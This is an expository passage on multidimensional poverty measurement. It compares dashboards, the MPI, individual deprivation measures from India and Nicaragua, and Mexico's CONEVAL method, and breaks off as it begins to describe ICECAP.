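Alkire and Foster object to dashboards because separate national rates don't show whether the same people are deprived in several dimensions at once. The HDI doesn't show this either. UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI lowers the score for each dimension according to the inequality within it, but it still cannot show whether the people with the least schooling also die youngest.

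Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, compare dashboards, composite indices and counting measures like the MPI against eight criteria, and conclude that only counting measures meet all of them. This is not surprising, since Alkire and Foster invented the counting method and one criterion requires a measure to record the same person's situation in several dimensions. But we can test their point about overlapping deprivations without relying on the criteria.

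Three hypothetical villages have ten people each, and deprivation is measured by three equally weighted indicators: food, water and schooling. In Northfield, two people lack all three and the other eight lack nothing. In Southfield, two people lack only food, two lack only water and two lack only schooling. In Eastfield, one person lacks food and water, one lacks water and schooling, and one lacks food and schooling. Each village's dashboard shows that 20 per cent of people lack food, 20 per cent lack water and 20 per cent lack schooling.

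| Village | Who is deprived | M if one deprivation makes a person poor | M if it takes two | M if it takes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | Two people, in three things each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Southfield | Six people, in one thing each | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastfield | Three people, in two things each | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

If one deprivation is enough to make someone poor, M is 0.2 in all three villages, because M is then the weighted average of the three rates on the dashboard and doesn't depend on who has which deprivation. If poverty requires two deprivations, nobody in Southfield is poor and its M falls to 0, while Northfield's stays at 0.2.

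So M reflects overlap only partly, and only through the poverty cutoff. With a cutoff of two, Northfield and Eastfield still have the same M, although two people in Northfield lack everything and nobody in Eastfield does. The cutoff is also a judgement that a reasonable person could reject. At this cutoff, Southfield scores 0, the same as a village where everyone has food, water and schooling, although six of Southfield's ten people lack one of the three.

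The villages differ in headcount share and intensity of poverty, both of which UNDP publishes alongside M, under any of these cutoffs, though these measures are also 0 wherever nobody counts as poor. If one deprivation is enough to count as poor, 20 per cent of people in Northfield are poor and lack everything on the list, while 60 per cent in Southfield are poor and lack a third of it. This supports Alkire and Foster's case for collecting the data person by person more than it supports using M as the headline number.

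How much the overlap matters also depends on how the data will be used. An engineer counting the people who need a water connection will find two in each village, so the dashboard is enough. A social worker who can visit only two homes could reach every deprived person in Northfield, but only a third of those in Southfield.

Alkire and colleagues grant that a dashboard could include some information on overlaps if several indicators come from the same survey. A fourth row, for example, could give the share of people with at least two deprivations, which is 20 per cent in Northfield, 0 in Southfield and 30 per cent in Eastfield. This would meet much of their objection without combining the other rows. It would still involve weights, because counting deprivations treats them as equally important.

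### Showing the overlap without an index

The economists Francisco Ferreira and María Ana Lugo (2012) thought that analysts did not have to choose between one index and a dashboard, and they described three other ways to analyse overlapping deprivations.

The simplest is a Venn diagram with a circle for each deprivation. In Northfield, both deprived people are in the area where all three circles meet, and in Southfield all six are in areas where no circles overlap. Readers can see who has which deprivations without anyone choosing weights or a poverty cutoff. But the diagram becomes unreadable as indicators are added, because three indicators allow eight combinations and the MPI's ten allow 1,024.

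Another method, multivariate stochastic dominance, ranks two populations only if one has less poverty than the other across a range of cutoffs and ways of combining the dimensions. It resembles Sen's intersection approach, applied to populations instead of individuals. Southfield has more people with at least one deprivation, and Northfield has more with all three, so the method does not rank the villages unless we add an assumption. If we assume each deprivation is worse for someone who already has others, Northfield is poorer.

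The third method uses a copula, a mathematical function that describes how closely people's positions in different dimensions are related, separately from how many people are badly off in each. In Northfield, everyone who lacks water also lacks food. In Eastfield half do, and in Southfield none do. A statistical office could publish a figure like this beside its dashboard to show whether deprivations were becoming more concentrated in the same people, even if the separate rates stayed the same.

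Ferreira (2012) points out in *Multidimensional poverty analysis* that all three methods use information about how deprivations are jointly distributed, which dashboards leave out. The methods therefore need data on every dimension for the same people. A country that takes its school figures from the education ministry and its nutrition figures from a health survey cannot use any of them or calculate M. Such a country's immediate problem is a lack of suitable surveys, whichever side it takes in the dispute.

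### What the United Nations' experts recommended in 2026

In May 2025, the United Nations Secretary-General appointed a group of experts to propose a small set of indicators to complement GDP. Their report, *Counting What Counts* (UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, 2026), recommends a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals. One of the 31 is a multidimensional poverty index, listed under "overlapping deprivations" with UNDP as its source. *How should we measure progress in the 21st century* (Alkire, 2026) confirms that this is the global MPI.

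The dashboard therefore includes a composite index, the MPI, as one of its rows. This seems sensible, since the other rows cannot show overlapping deprivations and the MPI does not have to summarise everything else. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP classes the MPI as an indicator with an established method that countries do not yet produce regularly enough, and calls for investment in more frequent surveys.

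The experts also wanted a headline figure to publish next to GDP. They thought a dashboard was too complex for that purpose, because it cannot show whether a country is better off when one indicator improves and another gets worse. But they could not agree which figure to use. They described the HDI's equal weights as transparent but "essentially arbitrary". In their view, weights from statistical patterns in the data hide the value judgements behind them, and weights from expert panels or public consultations depend on whose views are included.

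They set out two possible headline figures. One is average household income, raised or lowered according to how equal a country's incomes are. The other starts from that adjusted figure and reduces it further if health, environmental quality or other outcomes fall short of a benchmark, such as the median country's. The size of each reduction would depend on how much people value the outcome. This is close to equivalent income, an idea that Fleurbaey, one of the group's advisers, has developed.

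Weights based on people's preferences would address part of Ravallion's complaint. The value of a year of life would depend on evidence about what people would give up for it, and no longer partly on the lower limit of an income scale. That value would probably still be lower in dollars in poor countries, because people there have less to give up. Ravallion noted that rich people can and do spend more to live longer, but he left open how far a measure of human development should reflect that. The experts say that usable estimates exist for health but not yet for some other dimensions.

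Spain and Guyana are now leading talks between governments on the recommendations at the United Nations. The experts did not take up everything that Alkire and colleagues proposed in 2025. That paper also recommended a counting index of well-being, modelled on Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index, which sets a sufficient level for each of 33 indicators in nine areas of life. People who reach that level in two thirds of the indicators, by weight, count as at least moderately happy, so they can go without some of the things on the list and still count as living well. In the 2022 results, some of Bhutan's poorer regions scored higher than its prosperous towns, partly because they had stronger communities. An index like the HDI does not allow for people choosing to go without something, because more of any component always raises the score.

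The paper also proposed a second poverty index with more demanding cutoffs for middle-income and richer countries. Without one, the experts' dashboard has a gap, because they had to propose indicators that apply everywhere and the global MPI covers mainly developing countries. In a country where almost every household has electricity and someone with six years of schooling, the global MPI would be close to 0, and the dashboard's row for overlapping deprivations would show very little about who is badly off.

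## Measuring persons instead of households: the Individual Deprivation Measure

The HDI describes countries and the MPI describes households, so neither shows whether one member of a family is worse off than another. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure each person's deprivation instead. One group designed a new survey, the Individual Deprivation Measure, now called Equality Insights. Others have recalculated poverty from existing surveys and found that household data can make people look better or worse off than they are.

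The MPI's definitions miss some deprived people and count others who are not deprived. Under UNDP's rules, one member with six years of schooling makes the whole household count as not deprived in schooling, while one child out of school or one undernourished member makes everyone count as deprived in attendance or nutrition.

Suppose a family of five lives in a house with an earth floor, cooks with wood and shares a toilet with neighbours. The father has ten years of schooling, while the mother and grandmother have none. The 11-year-old son has left school, and the 8-year-old daughter attends school but is undernourished. Under the MPI's rules, everyone has a deprivation score of 9/18, made up of 3/18 for the son's absence from school, 3/18 for the daughter's undernourishment and 3/18 for the floor, fuel and toilet. We can keep the same weights and cutoff but record deprivations in health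 and education only for the person who has them. The table also shows what happens if the son goes back to school and the daughter gets enough to eat.

| Person | Household score now | Own score now | Household score later | Own score later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 9/18 | 3/18 | 3/18 | 3/18 |
| Mother | 9/18 | 6/18 | 3/18 | 6/18 |
| Grandmother | 9/18 | 6/18 | 3/18 | 6/18 |
| Son | 9/18 | 6/18 | 3/18 | 3/18 |
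| Daughter | 9/18 | 6/18 | 3/18 | 3/18 |
| Number of poor people | 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The household score now counts the father as poor because of his children's deprivations. Later, it hides the two women's lack of schooling because he went to school.

Klasen and Lahoti (2016), in *How Serious is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality in Multi-dimensional Poverty Indices?*, call a rule "expansive" if the best-off member's achievement makes the whole household count as non-deprived, and "restrictive" if the worst-off member's shortfall makes everyone count as deprived. An expansive rule can only undercount deprived people, while a restrictive rule can only overcount them. The MPI uses both kinds of rule, so nobody can tell in advance which error will be larger.

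The effect on inequality is also hard to predict. Researchers who assume that families share income equally always understate inequality between people, but a restrictive household rule can overstate it. Suppose two families have three children each, and one of the six children is out of school. The household rule marks all three children in that child's family as deprived, which gives a variance of 0.25. Recording each child separately gives 0.14.

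### A survey that began with poor people's answers

The MPI's designers relied on data from existing surveys. For *The Individual Deprivation Measure*, Wisor, Bessell and colleagues worked with researchers in Angola, Fiji, Indonesia, Malawi, Mozambique and the Philippines. Local teams asked men and women in poor communities how they understood poverty and hardship, whether these affected men and women differently, and how best to measure them. Pogge, who criticised Sen's approach as a theory of justice, was one of the nine authors.

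The team considered whether existing surveys could supply data for each indicator, but did not reject indicators for lack of data. The aim was to avoid carrying current data gaps into the future, according to *Lifting the lid on the household* (2014), published by the International Women's Development Agency, an Australian organisation that helped develop the measure.

The measure covers fifteen areas of life, including food, health, shelter and education, which the MPI also covers in some form. It adds violence, a person's say in decisions, unpaid work and the use of time. AFFPC's *Gender and Poverty as a Feminist Foreign Policy priority* (2023) traces some of these additions to research by Sylvia Chant, who found that women's responsibility for coping with poverty was growing while they had less and less choice about taking it on. Household income would not reveal this, because a woman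 might maintain that income by working longer hours.

The survey's interviewers ideally speak to every adult in a household, not only its head. Some of the fifteen areas would be hard to cover any other way, because a head of household might not know about a relative's experience of violence, or might be responsible for it. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), the current version also asks about menstrual hygiene and uses assets to assess people's financial circumstances.

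The measure scores the severity of a deprivation from 0 to 4, which Crawford (2018) presents as a way to show the intensity of poverty. Unlike the MPI's yes-or-no data, the scores distinguish someone slightly short of food from someone close to starving, but averaging them treats every step on the scale as equally large.

Individual interviews also let researchers break results down by sex, age, disability and place. The breakdown by disability matters because the MPI does not record conversion factors. A man who cannot get down the steps of his house has the same MPI score as the relatives he lives with, who can. To see the difference, researchers need to know who is disabled and what each person in the house lacks.

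Klasen and Lahoti report that Bessell applied the measure to adults in the Philippines and found rather little inequality between men and women. They also criticise such studies for relying on small, detailed and often custom-made surveys, which are costly and hard to repeat in many countries. They use a large general survey instead, which covers far more people but fewer areas of life.

### The same people counted in two ways

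Two studies from India calculate poverty by household and by person from the same data. *Moving from the Household to the Individual* (Vijaya, Lahoti and Swaminathan, 2013) uses a 2010 survey of the state of Karnataka. The survey recorded which family members owned the house and land, and whether women said they could travel alone to places such as the market, a health facility or their parents' home.

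The index gives equal weight to education, living standards, productive assets and empowerment, and counts anyone with a deprivation score of at least 0.3 as poor. In the household version, if one adult has five years of schooling, nobody in the household counts as deprived in schooling, and if anyone owns a house or land, nobody counts as deprived in ownership. In the individual version, each adult needs their own schooling, and an adult who owns neither the house nor any farmland, alone or jointly, scores 0.125.

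A woman with little schooling and no property scores at least 0.375 and is therefore poor, even if her husband is educated and owns the farm.

Klasen and Lahoti used a 2012 national survey of 42,152 households. Their individual index has the MPI's three dimensions and includes children. To make the comparison fair, they built a household version with nearly the same indicators.

| Result | Karnataka, adults | India, all ages |
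|---|---|---|
| Poor by household | 22% | 38% |
| Poor by person | 49% | 44% |
| Women and girls poor, by household and by person | 22%, then 68% | 39%, then 50% |
| Men and boys poor, by household and by person | 21%, then 30% | 38%, then 38% |
| Poor themselves, but in a household that is not | 32% | 15% |
| Not poor themselves, but in a poor household | 4% | 9% |

In Karnataka, 65 per cent of the poor adults lived in households that were not poor. They numbered about 3,540 of the 11,092 adults in the study, and a benefit that goes only to poor households would miss them all. About 480 other adults, nearly all of them men, lived in poor households but were not poor themselves.

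The national study shows that a poverty rate can be right while many of the individual classifications are wrong. The rate for men and boys is 38 per cent in both the household and individual versions, but the household version misclassifies 22 per cent of them. Half of these errors class a poor person as not poor and half do the reverse, so they cancel out in the total. Among women and girls, the household version misses the poverty of 19 per cent and wrongly classes only 8 per cent as poor. The paper's abstract gives the gap between the sexes in the individual version as 14 percentage points, but its tables give 12.

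The effect of measuring poverty by person instead of by household also depends on age. Among children aged 7 to 18, the share in poverty falls from over 40 per cent to 29 per cent. Among women aged 50 and over, it rises from 40 to 78 per cent.

Before these studies, researchers often compared households headed by women with those headed by men to find out whether women were poorer. In Karnataka, 23 per cent of households headed by women were poor, against 25 per cent of those headed by men, which would suggest that women were slightly better off. But 55 per cent of poor women lived in non-poor households headed by men, so this comparison does not capture their poverty.

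### How much depends on the choice of indicators

Measuring persons instead of households raises the deprivation rate for schooling but lowers it for nutrition. In the national data, 10 per cent of people live in a household where nobody has five years of schooling, but 36 per cent lack enough schooling themselves. The household rule for nutrition counts everyone as deprived if any member is undernourished. Under that rule 47 per cent of people are deprived, while only 22 per cent are undernourished themselves.

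Schooling explains most of the rise in poverty among women when poverty is measured for individuals instead of households. The MPI divides education between adults' years of schooling and children's attendance, but no single person can be deprived in both, so Klasen and Lahoti use one schooling indicator that carries education's full one-third weight. Since the poverty cutoff is also a third, anyone without enough schooling is counted as poor, whatever else they have. They make up about four fifths of the poor in the individual version.

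When Klasen and Lahoti cut the weight of education to a quarter and raised that of health to a half, 44 per cent of women and girls were poor, compared with 36 per cent of men and boys. This narrowed the gap from 12 percentage points to 8, and it was at least 8 in every alternative they tried. The finding that Indian women are poorer is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the difference depends on a judgement about how much schooling should count. For a woman of 60, the education indicator mainly reflects her childhood, and few policies today could change her score on it.

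The Karnataka results depend on the assumption that no man was deprived in empowerment. Field tests suggested that men did not face limits on travel, so interviewers asked only women about such limits. Without the empowerment dimension, 65 per cent of women and 47 per cent of men are poor, and the gap falls from 39 points to 18. However, the survey had no data on health, which Vijaya and colleagues think makes their gap too small.

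The household version handles empowerment much worse than the individual version. It assigns the women's answers to the whole household, so a man who forbids his wife to travel alone also gets a higher deprivation score. The individual version at least assigns the deprivation to the person who experiences it. The empowerment questions also come closer to capability than anything in the MPI does, because they ask whether a woman may go to the market, not whether she went, so a woman who stays at home by choice would not count as deprived.

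Some results hardly change when researchers count persons instead of households. Klasen and Lahoti ranked the Indian states both ways, with Kerala the least poor and Bihar the poorest, and the two rankings had a correlation of more than 0.97. A government could rely on household data to decide which states should get more money, but the same data could badly mislead it when deciding whether to help older women or which adults should receive a pension.

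### Individual data do not always show that women are poorer

The result was different in Nicaragua. Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen (2018), in *Gender and Multidimensional Poverty in Nicaragua*, used a 2014 national survey to classify 29,381 people by their own schooling and health and by their household's living standards. They found that 56.5 per cent of women and girls were poor, slightly less than the 58.9 per cent of men and boys. Women and girls were more likely to report illness but less likely to lack schooling.

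Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen then added a fourth dimension, employment, for adults aged 18 to 59. People count as deprived if they are unemployed, work without pay, have given up looking for work, or stay at home to look after the house or relatives. With this dimension included, 74.4 per cent of women and 69.7 per cent of men were poor. Inequality among poor women was about twice as high as among poor men.

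Whether women in Nicaragua are poorer than men depends on whether unpaid housework counts as a deprivation. Counting it is reasonable, since a woman without her own income has fewer options if she wants to leave her household. But the indicator records only what people do, so it cannot distinguish a mother who would rather be at home from one who has no alternative. Sen's distinction between fasting by choice and starving applies here too. Asking whether she could take a job if she wanted one would come closer to measuring her capability.

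The health indicator has a similar weakness. Klasen and Lahoti considered using reports of serious illness and disability in India but dropped them, partly because people with poor medical care may regard their symptoms as normal. In their data, richer people were slightly more likely than poorer people to report these problems. Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen had to rely on reported illness because the Nicaraguan survey did not measure nutrition. Interviewing each person separately does not solve the problem Sen identified, that deprived people may lower their expectations.

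Espinoza-Delgado and Klasen also cite a study of Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru in which poverty was consistently higher when measured by household than by person, the opposite of the pattern in India. The difference can go either way because the expansive and restrictive rules have opposite effects on the result. Researchers therefore can't raise another country's MPI by the amount found in Karnataka.

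### What households share

Measuring some things by household makes sense. A toilet serves everyone in a home and is hard to assign to one member in a survey. When Vijaya and colleagues asked about goods such as televisions and refrigerators, most families said that all members owned them jointly. Both Indian studies and the Nicaraguan one therefore give every member the household's score for living standards, so even their individual figures rely partly on household data.

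People who share a good may not benefit from it equally, however. In the national Indian data, 39 per cent of women aged 19 to 50 did most of the cooking on an unsafe stove, and almost no men of that age did. The smoke harms the whole family, but it harms the cook most. Klasen and Lahoti therefore give half the weight of the stove to everyone in the household and half to the person who cooks. They treat water similarly, using the time that the men or women of a household spend collecting it.

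The economists Kaushik Basu and James Foster, the co-inventor of the MPI's method, made a similar argument about literacy in 1998. A person who can't read is better off living with someone who can, because that person can explain a letter from a hospital or check a bill. This supports the MPI's rule that one educated member is enough for a household.

Vijaya and colleagues reply that family members may not have equal access to the one who can read, and that a wife who can't read may have less bargaining power with a husband who can than with one who can't. In some situations, a relative's education is also no substitute for one's own. Klasen and Lahoti mention laws in the Indian states of Rajasthan and Haryana that barred people without a minimum number of years of schooling from standing in local elections. A woman without the required schooling could get help with the forms from an educated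 husband but still could not stand.

Basu and Foster's point justifies treating a woman with an educated relative as less deprived than a woman without one, but not as if she had gone to school herself. An individual index could account for both her relative's education and her own lack of schooling by giving her part of the weight for schooling.

Another difficulty is that some indicators apply only to certain ages. School attendance doesn't apply to a grandmother, and a newborn baby can't have completed five years of schooling. The MPI avoids this by recording whether anyone in the household is deprived, but a household with no children then counts as not deprived in attendance or child mortality, which makes it less likely to be classed as poor. Individual indices need a different test for each age group, and the results can depend heavily on the tests chosen.

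Klasen and Lahoti classed children under seven as deprived in schooling if at least half the older members of their household lacked five years of schooling. By this rule, 54 per cent of boys and 56 per cent of girls under seven were poor. When they assumed that no child of this age was deprived in schooling, the figures fell to 18 and 19 per cent. This choice changes the poverty rate of young children far more than the gap between the sexes, so the study is much better evidence about women than about young children.

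Household data are also easier to collect. One person can describe the roof for everyone, while weighing or interviewing each member takes time and return visits. The Indian survey, though large, had weight and height for only 60 per cent of adults, and Klasen and Lahoti filled in the rest from other members of the same household. This hardly changed the averages, but the "individual" score of an adult who had not been weighed was still a guess based on relatives.

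### Which deprivations belong to one person

These studies suggest that researchers should decide on the unit separately for each indicator.

| Deprivation | Can a survey measure it for one person? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | Yes | Young children need a different test |
| School attendance | Yes | It applies only to children of school age |
| Undernourishment | Yes | Someone has to weigh and measure each person |
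| Illness | Yes, by asking | Answers depend on what people consider normal |
| Ownership of land or a house | Yes, if the survey records each owner | An owner may not control the property |
| Freedom to travel, a say in decisions, violence | Yes, by asking each person | Another member of the household can't reliably answer |
| Fuel and water | Partly, through the time each person spends cooking or fetching water | Few surveys record how people use their time |
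| Electricity, floor and toilet | Usually not | Members share them, and unequal use is hard to observe |
| Death of a child in the family | Not in these studies | Klasen and Lahoti count it against every member |

The table does not specify how to combine the indicators. An index with individual data on schooling and household data on housing will show differences between family members only in schooling, so schooling will seem to explain most of the inequality within families. In the Indian data, inequality in deprivation scores was about a third higher when measured by person than by household, and 30 per cent of the inequality among individuals was between members of the same household. Klasen and Lahoti expect better data on illness, and on who owns and uses a family's possessions, to show even larger differences.

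## Mexico's poverty law: deprivations defined by social rights

Mexico's Congress chose the indicators of deprivation and wrote them into law, whereas researchers who measured deprivation person by person had to choose and defend their own. The General Law of Social Development passed both houses unanimously and became law in January 2004. Its main aim is to secure the social rights in the Mexican constitution for everyone. Article 36 (Diario Oficial de la Federación, *Ley general de desarrollo social*, 2004) required the official poverty measure to cover at least eight indicators: income per person, the household's average shortfall in education, access to health care, access to social security, the quality and space of housing, basic services in the home, access to food, and social cohesion. Congress added access to a paved road in 2013.

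The law also created an evaluation council, CONEVAL, to write the rules for measuring poverty, and made those rules binding on every public body that runs a social programme. It required new poverty figures at least every two years for each state and every five years for each municipality.

Mexico's elected representatives chose the dimensions of poverty by vote, and they can change them, as they did in 2013. This is closer to the public reasoning Sen asked for than a philosopher's list. But Congress did not specify how much schooling is enough, how much weight each indicator gets, or how to combine income with the other dimensions.

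### How CONEVAL filled the gaps

CONEVAL worked on these questions from 2006 to 2009 and commissioned five proposals from outside experts, including James Foster. According to CONEVAL, four of the proposals combined all the dimensions in one index. The fifth, by David Gordon, followed the sociologist Peter Townsend in identifying poor people by two separate criteria, their resources and their standard of living. CONEVAL adopted Gordon's structure.

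Mexico's poverty measure compares income per person with the cost of two baskets of goods. One contains only food, and the other also includes the non-food goods and services that people normally consume. The measure also counts how many of six rights a person lacks: education, health care, social security, adequate housing, basic services at home, and food. This count excludes social cohesion and road access because they describe a community or a place.

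CONEVAL set the deprivation cutoff for each right using a legal standard if there was one, then the judgement of experts in the relevant public institutions, then statistical methods, and as a last resort its own reasoned decision. Basing cutoffs on the law gives them a public justification but also lets legislators change them. CONEVAL updated its *Metodología para la medición multidimensional de la pobreza en México* partly in response to a 2012 constitutional amendment that made upper secondary school compulsory. Raising the legal standard in this way can increase measured deprivation even if nobody's schooling has declined.

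Two of the six indicators, health care and social security, measure access rather than use. They are therefore closer to capabilities than most MPI indicators, since a healthy man who could see a doctor but never does is not deprived. Income, however, is still measured as a household total divided by the number of members.

### Four people on two axes

A person is poor if their income is below the cost of the full basket and they have at least one unmet right. A person is extremely poor if their income is too low to buy the food basket and they have at least three unmet rights. People with a low income and no unmet rights are "vulnerable by income", and people with enough income but at least one unmet right are "vulnerable by social deprivation". Everyone else is neither poor nor vulnerable.

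The cutoff of three came from a statistical procedure that Gordon proposed. Analysts tried every way of splitting people into less and more deprived groups, such as two or fewer unmet rights against three or more. For each split, they fitted a model that predicted a person's group from income and social characteristics, then kept the split that the model fitted best.

In September 2026, the full basket cost 4,951.66 pesos a month per person in cities, and the food basket cost 2,590.61 pesos, according to Crónica's *INEGI actualiza información* (2026). Suppose four people live in a city that month.

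| Person | Monthly income per head (pesos) | Rights not met | Official group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 4,900 | None | Vulnerable by income |
| Tomás | 4,900 | Social security | Poor |
| Rosa | 5,000 | All except food | Vulnerable by social deprivation |
| Iván | 2,500 | Health care, social security, food | Extremely poor |

Rosa lacks five rights but is not counted as poor, while Tomás lacks only one and is, because their incomes differ by 100 pesos a month. CONEVAL would answer that its statistics still include Rosa. It reports both vulnerable groups because it holds that social policy should end the deprivations of the whole population, not only those of the poor. But politicians and newspapers repeat the poverty figure, which excludes her.

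### From indivisible rights to equal weights

CONEVAL based three decisions on the law's language of rights. A right is either met or not, so there are no partial scores. No right ranks above another, so all count equally. A person who lacks any one of them is considered deprived. The updated edition adds that human rights are indivisible and interdependent, principles that have been in the constitution since 2011.

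Indivisibility is a good reason for the last of these decisions, but a weaker one for equal weights. If one right can't stand in for another, the natural conclusion is Nussbaum's, that nobody should add them up. A count with equal weights lets one right replace another. If Iván gained access to food but lost his water supply and drainage, he would still lack three rights, and his count would not change. The claim that no right is superior also doesn't prove that all rights are equal, since one could decline to rank them.

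The weights given to the different rights have no effect on who counts as poor, because a single unmet right is enough. They matter only for the line between poverty and extreme poverty, and for figures on how many rights poor people lack. The best defence of the Mexican rule is probably that it produces its headline number without anyone having to decide how much schooling is worth how much food.

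The rights in the law don't count equally in practice. Article 6 of the *Ley General de Desarrollo Social* (2004, current text from the Cámara de Diputados) names education, health, food, housing, a healthy environment, work, social security and non-discrimination. Housing accounts for two of the six possible deprivations, one for the building and one for its services, while a healthy environment, work and non-discrimination account for none.

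### Why income stays apart

CONEVAL kept income separate because it considered economic welfare and rights fundamentally different. If the two were averaged, a good salary could make up for having no health care, but people have rights whatever they earn. CONEVAL also did so because evaluators used to judge social programmes by their effect on income poverty, even when the programmes had little to do with income. With income and social rights on separate axes, evaluators can judge a drainage scheme by whether homes have drains.

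The remedies also differ by group. Elena needs money, Rosa needs public services, and Iván needs both. A single score for each person would hide these differences.

A weighted score can still reproduce the official list of poor people if low income gets half the total weight, each unmet right gets one twelfth, and the poverty cutoff is seven twelfths. Nobody can reach 7/12 without both a low income and an unmet right. Elena scores 6/12, Tomás 7/12, Rosa 5/12 and Iván 9/12, so only Tomás and Iván are poor. With the same weights and the MPI's cutoff of one third, all four would be poor. So the Mexican rule amounts to a particular, demanding choice of weights and cutoff.

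Mexico City's government combines the dimensions differently. Its evaluation council, Evalúa CDMX, measures degrees of deprivation in *Medición de la pobreza multidimensional 2024* (2025), rejecting the idea that people simply have a right or lack it. It gives income a weight of 0.40, unmet basic needs 0.33 and lack of free time 0.27. Julio Boltvinik, who helped develop this method, was one of the experts whose proposals CONEVAL had considered.

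About 72 per cent of Mexican households, or more than 94 million people, are poor by the capital's method, according to El Economista's *La pobreza no son números* (2026). The official figure is 38.5 million. The weights can't explain all of this gap, because the capital also uses a higher income line and counts shortage of time, which affects nearly two thirds of the population. But the rule for combining income and rights makes a large difference even on the same data. In the official data for 2024, 29.6 per cent of Mexicans had both a low income and an unmet right, and 67.5 per cent had at least one.

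### Higher incomes, less health care

The 2024 results are the latest. Infobae's *Día Internacional de la Erradicación de la Pobreza* (2026) compares them with those for 2016.

| Share of the population | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 43.2% | 29.6% |
| Extremely poor | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Income below the poverty line | 50.8% | 35.4% |
| No access to health care | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| No access to social security | 54.1% | 48.2% |
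| Inadequate housing | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| No basic services at home | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Inadequate access to food | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| At least one unmet right | 68.5% | 61.7% |

Poverty was 41.9 per cent in 2018, rose to 43.9 per cent in 2020, and fell to 36.3 per cent in 2022 and 29.6 per cent in 2024. The number of people without access to health care more than doubled between 2016 and 2024, to 44.5 million. That was still an improvement on 2022, when 39.1 per cent of the population lacked access, according to *Pobreza multidimensional, 2024* (2025), by the national statistics institute, INEGI.

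Poverty could fall so far while this right deteriorated because almost all of the fall came from a drop in the share of people with low incomes. In 2018, according to figures in Vocero, 49.9 per cent of people were below the income line and 41.9 per cent were poor, so the poor made up 84 per cent of the low-income group. In 2024 the figures were 35.4 and 29.6 per cent, and the poor again made up 84 per cent of that group. If only the share of people with low incomes had changed, the poverty rate would have fallen by almost exactly as much.

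If Tomás's income rises by 100 pesos in the same month that he loses access to health care, he goes from one unmet right to two but is no longer counted as poor.

Among people in poverty, the average number of unmet rights rose from 2.2 in 2016 to 2.5 in 2024. CONEVAL has its own version of the MPI's M, based on the six rights. Calculated from these rounded figures, it fell by 22 per cent, from 0.158 to 0.123, while the poverty rate fell by 31 per cent.

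Income measures alone show more progress. Rotativo's *La pobreza por ingresos en México bajó de 35.3% a 21.4%* (2026) reports that the share of Mexicans below the World Bank's line of 8.30 dollars a day fell from 35.3% to 21.4% between 2018 and 2024. The government credits higher wages, minimum wage increases, larger welfare programmes and new subcontracting rules. The columnist in El Economista worries about the welfare payments, because someone who would fall back below the line without them has more money but not necessarily more ability to earn it. Neither the income axis nor the social-rights axis can distinguish that person from someone with a secure job and the same income, unless the job also brings social security.

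### From CONEVAL to INEGI

A constitutional reform in December 2024 prepared for CONEVAL's closure. In July 2025, the Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2025) dissolved the council and gave its work on poverty to INEGI. A week later, INEGI announced that it would keep CONEVAL's method, and it published the 2024 results on 13 August.

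It is unclear whether the measure lost independence. CONEVAL had technical autonomy, but it belonged to the federal administration and came under the welfare ministry, whose programmes it evaluated. INEGI has its own standing in the constitution, and the decree requires it to be independent, objective, transparent and technically rigorous. But INEGI now runs the household survey, sets the rules for measuring poverty, calculates the result and evaluates the policies. Before 2025, CONEVAL had to work with INEGI's data and could question them.

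The decree also loosened Article 36. CONEVAL had to use information on the listed indicators in its measure, but INEGI must only try to produce that information. Crónica's *Medición oficial de pobreza* (2026), an opinion article, welcomes this freedom. It argues that the mandatory list stopped statisticians from building the measure on an explicit theory of poverty, without which they can't estimate measurement error or know whether figures are comparable. But a new Article 37 Bis limits INEGI's freedom by requiring that any revision still allow the earlier indicators to be estimated.

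There is already a dispute over whether the 2024 figures are comparable with older ones. In *El Consorcio propone mantener la colaboración con INEGI* (2025), the Consorcio por la Medición y la Evidencia, a group of think tanks, praises INEGI's professionalism and accepts that poverty fell, but considers the comparability of the health and water indicators unresolved. A critic in Vocero (2025) thinks the true lack of health care could be much higher. The rights axis contributed little to the fall in poverty, so an error in these two indicators would probably change the headline poverty figure only slightly, but it would matter much more for assessing changes in access to health care.

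### What the figures do to budgets

The law links the poverty measure to public money. Each year the president's government must review the "priority attention zones", areas with high poverty and marginalisation, using INEGI's results. The lower house then declares the zones when it approves the budget. Declared zones receive funds for the services they lack, tax incentives for businesses that create jobs, support for local production, and public works. The law also forbids the federal government to cut total social spending in real terms from one year to the next.

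The differences between places are large enough to guide this spending. In 2024, 66 per cent of people in Chiapas were poor, compared with 9.9 per cent in Baja California, and 43.8 per cent of rural Mexicans lacked basic services at home, compared with 5.8 per cent in towns and cities. But the zones can be as small as a village or city block. The law requires poverty figures only for states and, every five years, for municipalities, so officials need other data to choose between neighbourhoods.

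Judging policy by a measure also gives officials a reason to target the measure. The article in Crónica accuses the welfare ministry of doing this in 2015 and 2016, with a strategy designed to lower the indicators rather than poverty. The article compares this to a central bank fighting inflation by capping the prices of the goods in the inflation basket.

The two-axis rule makes some of these shortcuts easy. Either an extra 52 pesos a month or enrollment in social security would lift Tomás out of poverty, while Iván would need about 2,450 more pesos a month or access to three more social rights. An official who wanted to lower the poverty rate before the next survey would help Tomás first.

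## ICECAP: a questionnaire that puts values on capabilities

Mexico's poverty measure gives every right the same weight, while the ICECAP questionnaires use weights from a survey that asked the public how much each capability matters. People who fill in a questionnaire report how much they are able to do or have in five areas of life, and researchers use the weights to turn their answers into a score between 0 and 1.

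Health economists in Britain designed the questionnaires to compare treatments and services that compete for the same money. They usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life adjusted for the person's health. But a wheelchair may do nothing for an older person's health and still let her get about on her own, a benefit that a measure of health can easily miss. ICECAP's designers wanted to value changes in people's lives rather than count poor people, as the MPI does.

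### From interviews to five questions

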